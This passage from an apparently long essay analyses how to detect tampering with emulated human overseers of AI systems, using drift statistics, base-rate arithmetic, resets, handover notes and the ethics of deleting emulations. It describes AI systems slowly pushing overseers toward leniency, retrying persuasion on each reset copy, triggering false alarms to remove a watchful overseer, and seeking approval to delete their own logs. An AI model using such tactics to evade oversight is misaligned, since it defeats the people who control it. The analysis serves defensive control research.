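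Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the day's change in the score, and k is a small allowance, usually half the daily push the checker wants to detect. With k = 0.05s and daily changes of +s, −2s and +0.5s, the total goes from 0 to 0.95s, back to 0, and then to 0.45s. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long run of growing strictness can't leave a negative balance that later tampering would first have to offset. Natural change averages zero, so subtracting k each day tends to bring an untampered overseer's total back down. A daily push of 0.1s exceeds the allowance, so the total climbs by 0.05s a day on average.

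The checker raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen limit. By a standard approximation, a limit of 30s gives a false alarm about once in ten subjective years, and the checker detects the push after about 430 days on average, even if the push begins years into the overseer's service. This result depends on knowing roughly how large the push is. A push of 0.02s is smaller than the allowance, so the total would keep falling back to zero and could take many years to reach the limit.

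*A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* treats the same problem in continuous time, as a change in the drift of a Brownian motion (a random walk with infinitely small steps). It applies Page's statistic and accounts for the costs of sampling and of starting a test. These costs are tolerable for an overseer. At about $8,000 per hour-long test, daily testing for 857 days would cost about $7 million, compared with about $164 million to run the overseer for that long.

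Natural change may not be a random walk, though. An overseer's leniency might keep returning to a usual level, as a person's mood does. Suppose the score is pulled 1% of the way back to that level every day. The natural spread then levels off at about 7s, and the effect of the push levels off at 10s. A checker who made a single comparison with the snapshot would detect the tampering only about 41% of the time, no matter how long they waited. Averaging all the daily comparisons would raise this to 90% after roughly 857 days, as before. So accumulating evidence helps even if natural change isn't a random walk.

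### When the natural trend is unknown

These calculations assume that an untampered overseer's leniency stays the same on average, which it probably wouldn't. It may become more lenient as it finds that most requests are harmless, or stricter as it learns what to look for. If the checker knew this natural trend, they could subtract it from each day's change and use the same tests. But suppose they know it only roughly, with a standard deviation of u per day. The uncertainty about where an honest overseer should be after t days is then

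√(s²t + u²t²)

The first term comes from random daily variation and the second from not knowing the trend. Over time the second term dominates, so the uncertainty grows in proportion to time, as does the effect of the push. Waiting longer then adds little to the chance of detection. If u and the push are both 0.1s, that chance is 24% after 857 days and never exceeds 26%. The checker has a 90% chance of ever detecting a push only if the push is at least about three times as large as u.

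Watching more overseers doesn't solve this either. If an AI system pushes 25 overseers equally and their natural changes are independent, averaging their scores divides the chance variation by five. With a known trend, the wait would fall from 857 days to about 34. But if all 25 would naturally become more lenient at the same unknown rate, averaging doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with what Burr and colleagues call short-term systematic errors, such as those from recalibrating an instrument between inspections. Such an error is the same for every item in an inspection period, so measuring 100 items instead of one doesn't reduce it.

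Untampered control copies could provide an estimate of the trend, as long as they really share the overseer's trend. The overseer's own past is a cheaper source. Suppose the checker is confident that nobody interfered during the first T₀ days, measures the trend over that period, and compares it with the trend over t later days. Both measurements contain chance variation, so for a 90% chance of detecting a push of 0.1s, the two periods must satisfy

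1/T₀ + 1/t ≤ 1/857

With a clean record of 1,714 days, the checker needs another 1,714 days of observation. If the clean record is 857 days or shorter, no amount of later observation is enough. A push present from the first day would also become part of the supposedly natural trend.

An overseer's natural trend may also change over time. People usually learn a job fastest at the beginning, so an honest overseer's leniency might rise quickly in the first year and then level off. If tampering kept it rising at that first-year rate, the comparison with the first year would show nothing wrong. A checker who expected learning to slow down might become suspicious, but would need to know how quickly it should slow down for this overseer and this work.

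The checker can reduce the uncertainty by finding out whether the overseer's new opinions are correct. If the overseer approves 40 more requests than it used to, independent engineers can examine those requests for harm. Their findings may justify the extra leniency or count against it, and the checker doesn't have to predict how lenient an honest overseer would have become. This works for requests whose effects the engineers can observe, but they may not be able to tell whether the overseer is right in the cases where its judgment is most valuable.

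### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Even an accurate test can flag far more sound overseers than tampered ones. Suppose an adversary has tampered with 1 overseer in 1,000, and the test has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 overseers, 10 are tampered with, and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 9,990 sound ones. Only 9 of the roughly 509 flagged overseers, or 1.8%, are tampered with. In general, if π is the share of overseers tampered with (the base rate), D the detection rate and α the false-alarm rate, then

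P(tampered, given a flag) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)α)

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied similar arithmetic to screening government employees for spies. A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate, which can change when people lie or are merely anxious. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the spies, 1,606 people would fail the test, and 8 of them would be spies. With the threshold set to fail few innocent people, only 41 people would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The committee called this an unacceptable choice and concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough to rely on for such screening.

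These figures assume a polygraph accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median in the laboratory studies that the National Research Council reviewed was lower, at 0.86, and the committee thought that even the measured accuracy was almost certainly higher than accuracy in real use. Most of the experiments used staged crimes, and the conclusions applied to people with no training in beating the test. A checker would face a similar problem in measuring a detection rate for overseers. They could edit some test copies themselves and count how many the test flagged, but a real adversary might make different kinds of edits.

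The base rate is even harder to measure. The committee could presume that spies are rare among employees, but nobody has any record of tampering with emulated overseers. It would also depend on how capable the adversary was and how much access it had. With the same test, different base rates give very different results:

| Overseers tampered with | Tampered share of those flagged | Tampered share of those that pass |
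|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |

For a single overseer, the base rate is the checker's pre-test estimate of the chance that someone has tampered with it. If an AI system skilled at hacking has had access to the data centre for a year, 1 in 10 may be a better estimate than 1 in 1,000.

Tampering may also come in clusters, which spying usually doesn't. If 20 overseers run the same software, one break-in could affect all of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a checker would expect about one flag among 20 sound overseers, so 15 flags at once would suggest a common cause. That cause might be an intrusion or a discovery that legitimately changed the overseers' minds.

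A checker could reduce the proportion of flagged overseers that are false alarms by setting a stricter limit. If 1 in 1,000 overseers has been tampered with and the checker detects 90% of those, half of the flagged overseers would have been tampered with at a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. But the stricter limit would also delay detection. In the random-walk example with a known trend, the wait for a 90% chance of detecting the push would rise from 857 days to about 1,940.

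It may be better to accept the false alarms and investigate them. The National Research Council observes that doctors sometimes screen with an imperfect test because they can follow a positive result with a more accurate one, which is usually more expensive or invasive. The polygraph had no such follow-up test, so the council's committee advised that a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against an employee. Before the committee reported, Congress had told the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph programme in light of the findings. Years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding the programme and ending polygraph screening among the options.

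For state edits, the checker can follow up with a more accurate test by replaying a flagged overseer's log. If the first test flags about 5% of overseers, replaying the whole record of each one would add only about 5% to the computation needed to run them all. Forethought suggests a similar approach, starting with tests that need few resources and moving on to more demanding ones if the results or other information raise suspicion. A flag caused by input manipulation would still be difficult to resolve, since the replay would match.

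An overseer that passes a test may still have been tampered with. The National Research Council warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. If a test detects 90% of tampering, passing it lowers the probability of tampering from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. But the slow push has only a 6% chance of raising a flag when the checker renews the reference daily and doesn't add up the results, so passing one such check lowers the probability of that kind of tampering only to about 1 in 1,012. A detection rate therefore means little unless the checker specifies which tampering it applies to. Nuclear inspectors already do this, and Burr and colleagues describe how to estimate detection probabilities for specified scenarios of misuse. A checker who clears an overseer could likewise report the smallest push that the test had a 90% chance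 of detecting, and the natural trend assumed in calculating it.

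## Replacing an overseer instead of clearing it

Replacing an overseer with a fresh copy of a trusted snapshot removes any changes, whether they came from drift or tampering, so operators may not need to know the cause. But replacement has drawbacks, and some later decisions still depend on what caused the change.

### Frequent resets

In his 2010 paper, Shulman proposed that an organisation choose one saved state, test copies of it exhaustively, and let each copy work only briefly before replacing it with a fresh copy of the same state. He offered this as a way to prevent "ideological drift" among emulated soldiers, officials and police. He dealt with tampering separately, suggesting that emulated monitoring teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from it. But replacing a copy also removes edits to its state, because the operators discard the edited values along with the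 copy.

Resets also limit gradual manipulation. In the earlier random-walk example, an AI system's steady influence had to continue for 857 days before a comparison with the snapshot had a 90% chance of revealing it. By then, the overseer would approve about 43 extra requests on a list of 1,000. If the operators replaced the overseer every 30 days, the same influence would add at most 1.5 approvals. Forethought adds that resets make testing easier, because testers can concentrate on what a copy might encounter in a short working life.

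A reset doesn't protect the next copy. An intruder who still has access can repeat the edit, and an AI system can repeat an argument that worked. The new copy also won't remember earlier attempts. If an AI system has a 2% chance of talking any one copy into a dangerous approval and tries once with each, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 copies. An overseer that remembered the first few attempts would probably have become suspicious, so the operators would need to keep a record of refused requests and show it to every copy.

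### Hanson's reply, and supervision by less-changed minds

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, the economist Robin Hanson argues that an organisation that allowed only short-lived copies of one emulation could innovate much less. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge their adaptations into one mind. The copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

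Hanson was writing about a whole economy, but overseers would have the same difficulty. One might learn to recognise faked safety tests while another learned how AI systems disguise requests for computing time, and the operators couldn't combine both skills in a single snapshot. Hanson also doubts that anyone can easily separate a mind's values from the rest of it, and expects that detecting differences in values could take a lot of resources. This favours resets, because they reduce the checking needed.

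For longer jobs, Shulman suggests letting an emulation learn what it needs, saving a new snapshot, and starting the short-lived copies from that. A subjective month of study would cost about $6 million at five times real time, but the operators would pay for it only once. The new snapshot would also preserve any other changes from that month, so it would be safest for the emulation to study without any contact with the AI systems it will supervise. That works for software engineering or the history of past incidents, but not for skills that an overseer can learn only by dealing with those systems.

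Forethought accepts that constant resets would make it impossible to act competently in the world, so it recommends them for tasks that don't need much accumulated knowledge. For other tasks, minds that have changed less would supervise those that have changed more. A researcher might spend a long time on a subject, for example, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design. These copies might not understand the value of all the researcher's work, but they could still prevent a catastrophe.

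For an overseer, this could mean that a long-running emulation investigates requests and can refuse them alone, but needs a fresh copy's agreement to approve anything that could do serious damage. An edit that made only the long-running emulation more lenient would then achieve little. A copy that knows nothing about the past year can still see that a request would let an AI system delete its own logs. If the copy spent four subjective hours on each of 100 high-risk requests a year, it would add about $3.2 million to the $70 million cost of running the overseer.

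The arrangement is weaker when the danger isn't visible in the request, because the fresh copy would have to ask the overseer for an explanation, which might be misleading. Forethought suggests that a supervisor could instead monitor selected parts of the other mind and notice a change in its goals without hearing the arguments that caused it. For an emulation, that would require a way to read goals from neurons, which nobody has.

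### What a successor inherits from notes

When a fresh copy takes over completely, it needs handover notes on open cases and past incidents. A manipulated overseer could pass on its mistaken beliefs in these notes without intending any harm.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) studied a comparable problem in language models. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages urged it to reduce emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its goal within 30 steps, but the newer ones hardly drifted. The newer models then received the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, adopted the drift and generally increased it. Some others seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to pursue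 it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the setups.

In another version, the fund had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then pursue profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and the next ten steps before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the environmental stocks the fund already held. A new overseer might similarly judge every new request well but leave its predecessor's bad approvals in force. Clearer instructions may help, since in a related test GPT-5-mini followed the profit goal consistently only when its instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. Operators should therefore tell a successor to review existing permissions as well as new requests.

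These experiments only loosely resemble reading handover notes. The models received a full record of earlier actions as part of their own conversation, whereas a person reading notes knows that someone else made the decisions. But an emulation might trust notes from another copy of itself almost as much as its own diary.

Screening the notes for suspicious content might not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a reported effect in which one language model passes on a trait, such as an obsession with cats, to another model trained only on number sequences from the first. The paper argues that this is a fragile side effect of LoRA, a training method that adjusts relatively few values, because the effect disappears when training adjusts the whole model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the effect as more significant and reports that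 training a model on one trait can also influence related ones, so a test for the original trait alone might miss something. Nobody knows whether reading notes could affect a person in a similar way. Misleading statements and omissions are a much more obvious danger.

Shulman suggests restricting monitoring teams to short, public messages, which would leave little room for hidden codes. Handover notes could follow the same rule and refer the successor to signed reports in the log. The outgoing overseer would list the engineers' reports that led it to conclude that second reviews are usually unnecessary, instead of writing the conclusion itself. It could still choose a one-sided list, so having a fresh copy choose the reports would be safer. But short notes can't convey much of what an overseer has learned from thousands of cases.

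### Repeated flaws and lost lessons

If the snapshot has a flaw that the tests missed, every copy starts with it. Suppose the scanned person tends to trust anyone who admits to a small mistake. An AI system that discovered this could use it against every successor, whereas a continuing overseer might learn from being fooled once. Starting successors from scans of several people would reduce the danger, but each scan would need its own set of tests. Once the operators know about a flaw, they can train one copy to avoid it and use that copy as the new snapshot.

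Resets also erase moral learning. Over two years, an overseer might come to believe that its original rules neglect people outside the company. A successor could read that conclusion in the notes but, without the experience that led to it, might reasonably dismiss it as drift.

Repeated resets offer one way to test such a lesson. If eight out of ten successors reach the same view while working on different cases, an edit to a single copy can't explain the agreement. Once the operators had ruled out a shared source of manipulation, such as one AI system that had written to all eight, they could consider training the view into the next snapshot.

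### A rule for replacement

Let p be the probability that somebody has tampered with the overseer, H the harm from leaving a tampered overseer in its post, and C the cost of replacement, including the lost experience. If replacement would prevent the harm, the operators should replace the overseer when

pH > C

In the earlier example of screening for tampering, only 1.8% of flagged overseers had been tampered with. If H is 100 times C, the expected harm from keeping a flagged overseer is 0.018 × 100C, or 1.8C. This is more than C, so the operators should replace the overseer even though it is probably sound. They should do so whenever p exceeds C/H, which is 1% here. An overseer that passed the test has only about a 0.01% probability of having been tampered with, so it should stay.

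The example had 10,000 overseers, 10 of them tampered with, and a test that flagged about 509, including 9 of the 10. The total costs are:

| Policy | Cost of replacements | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace nobody | 0 | 1,000C | 1,000C |
| Replace those flagged | 509C | 100C | 609C |
| Replace everyone | 10,000C | 0 | 10,000C |

So even a test whose flags are mostly false alarms can be worth using. But these totals assume that nobody will tamper with the successors. If a successor has a probability q of being tampered with too, replacement prevents only (p − q)H of expected harm. With q at 1%, that comes to 0.8C, and replacement is not worthwhile until the operators improve their security.

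The operators could also suspend the overseer and replay its log before deciding. If the replay costs R and would certainly reveal the tampering, this policy costs R + pC on average, because they replace the overseer only if the replay fails to match. This is cheaper than immediate replacement if R is less than (1 − p)C, which is about 98% of C. Replaying a subjective year at five times real time costs $70 million, about the same as giving a successor another year of experience. If replacement would lose only that year, a full replay isn't worth its price, though a partial one might be. A replay also wouldn't reveal input manipulation.

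Estimating H is the hardest part, since nobody knows what a corrupted overseer might approve. An AI system could also exploit the rule by triggering a false alarm to get rid of an observant overseer. Replacing overseers on a fixed schedule would avoid this, because the AI system couldn't influence the timing, but the operators would lose experienced overseers more often.

### If ending an overseer is a harm

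The rule treats the overseer as equipment. If an emulated person can be harmed, the harms of replacement may include ending that person's life.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of people. The company repeatedly tests and alters Emma until her goals suit it, deleting many copies in the process. It often returns her to earlier, more productive states, much as Shulman proposed. She does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her, including destruction and deception.

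They reject the defence that the company destroys copies of Emma to protect others, because she poses no immediate threat for much of the process and the company created the danger itself. They compare destroying her to assassinating innocent scientists because somebody could misuse their abilities. This objection applies strongly to the replacement rule. If replacement means deletion, the operators would delete about 500 sound overseers to stop 9 tampered ones, and those 9 would be victims too.

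The problem remains even if we are unsure whether emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad consider it unreasonable to assign less than a 1% probability to Emma's interests mattering as much as an ordinary person's, and argue that even 1% would create a serious moral risk. If m is that probability and E is the harm of ending a person, one could change the rule to pH > C + mE. In the example, replacement would then be right only if mE were less than 0.8C. But this rule may still be too permissive because, as Bradley and Saad point out, people normally demand a very strong justification for harming some individuals to possibly benefit others.

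How bad it is to delete an emulation may depend on how recent the backup is. Shulman reports a view that deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy made the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night's drinking. He cites Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which makes a similar comparison to forgetting a drunken party. Hanson acknowledged that many people would refuse to risk such a "death", but predicted that emulations who didn't mind would become more common. This prediction doesn't show that their attitude is correct.

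The comparison is also less convincing when the backup is old. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, an AI person who dies in a parachuting accident and returns from a backup made five months earlier. She loses some memories and has to retake a knitting course. If her last backup were ten years old, she would lose far more, and if it dated from when she was five, the loss would be much more like death. Schwitzgebel suggests death may be a matter of degree.

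This creates a conflict between kindness and security. Suppose an overseer has served for three years, and the 1.8% probability of tampering is spread evenly over that time. Restoring last month's snapshot would erase only a month of the overseer's memories, but would leave 35/36 of that probability. Restoring the first-day snapshot would remove all of it, but would erase all three years of memories.

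Consent might justify some of these losses. Hanson, replying to Shulman, notes that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they exist. Bradley and Saad object that Emma can't have consented to the process that shaped her willingness to consent, and that consent at one stage doesn't guarantee consent later. Their first objection is weaker for an overseer scanned from a single adult, who could agree before the scan. The second still applies, because someone who accepted replacement in advance might feel differently after three years of work and friendships.

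Testing raises similar problems. Emma's company repeatedly makes her think she has escaped, to see what she does, and Bradley and Saad argue that deception on this scale wrongs her. A checker who puts test copies through staged emergencies deceives them too, and usually ends them afterwards. One test a day for 857 days would mean starting and ending 857 copies. The scanned person could agree to unannounced tests, as employees agree to fire drills, but their consent wouldn't settle whether ending the copies is acceptable.

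Operators can avoid some of the harm by removing a suspect overseer without deleting it. To protect people, they only need to take away its authority. They could pause it, store its final state, and perhaps restart it if later evidence cleared it. Storing a few petabytes would be cheap compared with the $40,000 an hour it takes to keep the emulation running. But an indefinite pause might amount to deletion in practice, and Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the backups.

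### When the cause still matters

A stored final state is also evidence. If an intruder edited the overseer, replacing it leaves the intruder free to edit the next one, and other overseers on the same computers may be at risk. The operators should save the overseer's state and log before the replacement starts work. Replay could then show roughly when an edit occurred, which would help them identify who had access at the time. If the cause was manipulation by an AI system, they would instead need to restrict that system's messages. If it was exhaustion, shorter shifts might be enough.

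The cause also affects which past decisions need review. Suppose an overseer approved 1,000 requests in a year, and a fresh copy needs one subjective hour to review each. Reviewing them all would cost about $8 million. If replay showed that the only edit happened at the start of the last month, the operators could begin with the 83 or so requests approved since then, for roughly $670,000. Without a date, they would have to review the whole year or accept the risk that a harmful permission remained in force.

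A successor may also have to deal with its predecessor's promises. Schwitzgebel asks whether the restored Shriya should give lectures she agreed to after her last backup. He thinks perhaps she should if the backup was five months old, but maybe not if it was five years old. An overseer might similarly have promised a team of engineers that their project could continue. The successor has good reason to keep that promise if its predecessor made it after careful study, but good reason to reconsider if an AI system tricked its predecessor into making it. Even then, the engineers may deserve compensation.

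Finally, the distinction matters for treating the overseer fairly. A sound overseer has a claim to keep its reputation and perhaps its job. An overseer that an intruder has edited is a victim, and might want the operators to undo the edit while preserving as many of its memories as possible.

Unfair treatment could also make tampering harder to detect. In the earlier example, an overseer's report that something felt strange multiplied the odds of tampering by 25. If the initial probability was 1 in 1,000, the report would raise it to about 2.4%, which is above the 1% threshold for replacement. An overseer that expected the operators to delete it after such a report would have a strong reason to keep quiet. It would have less to fear if they had promised to pause it, investigate, and restart it unless they found something wrong.
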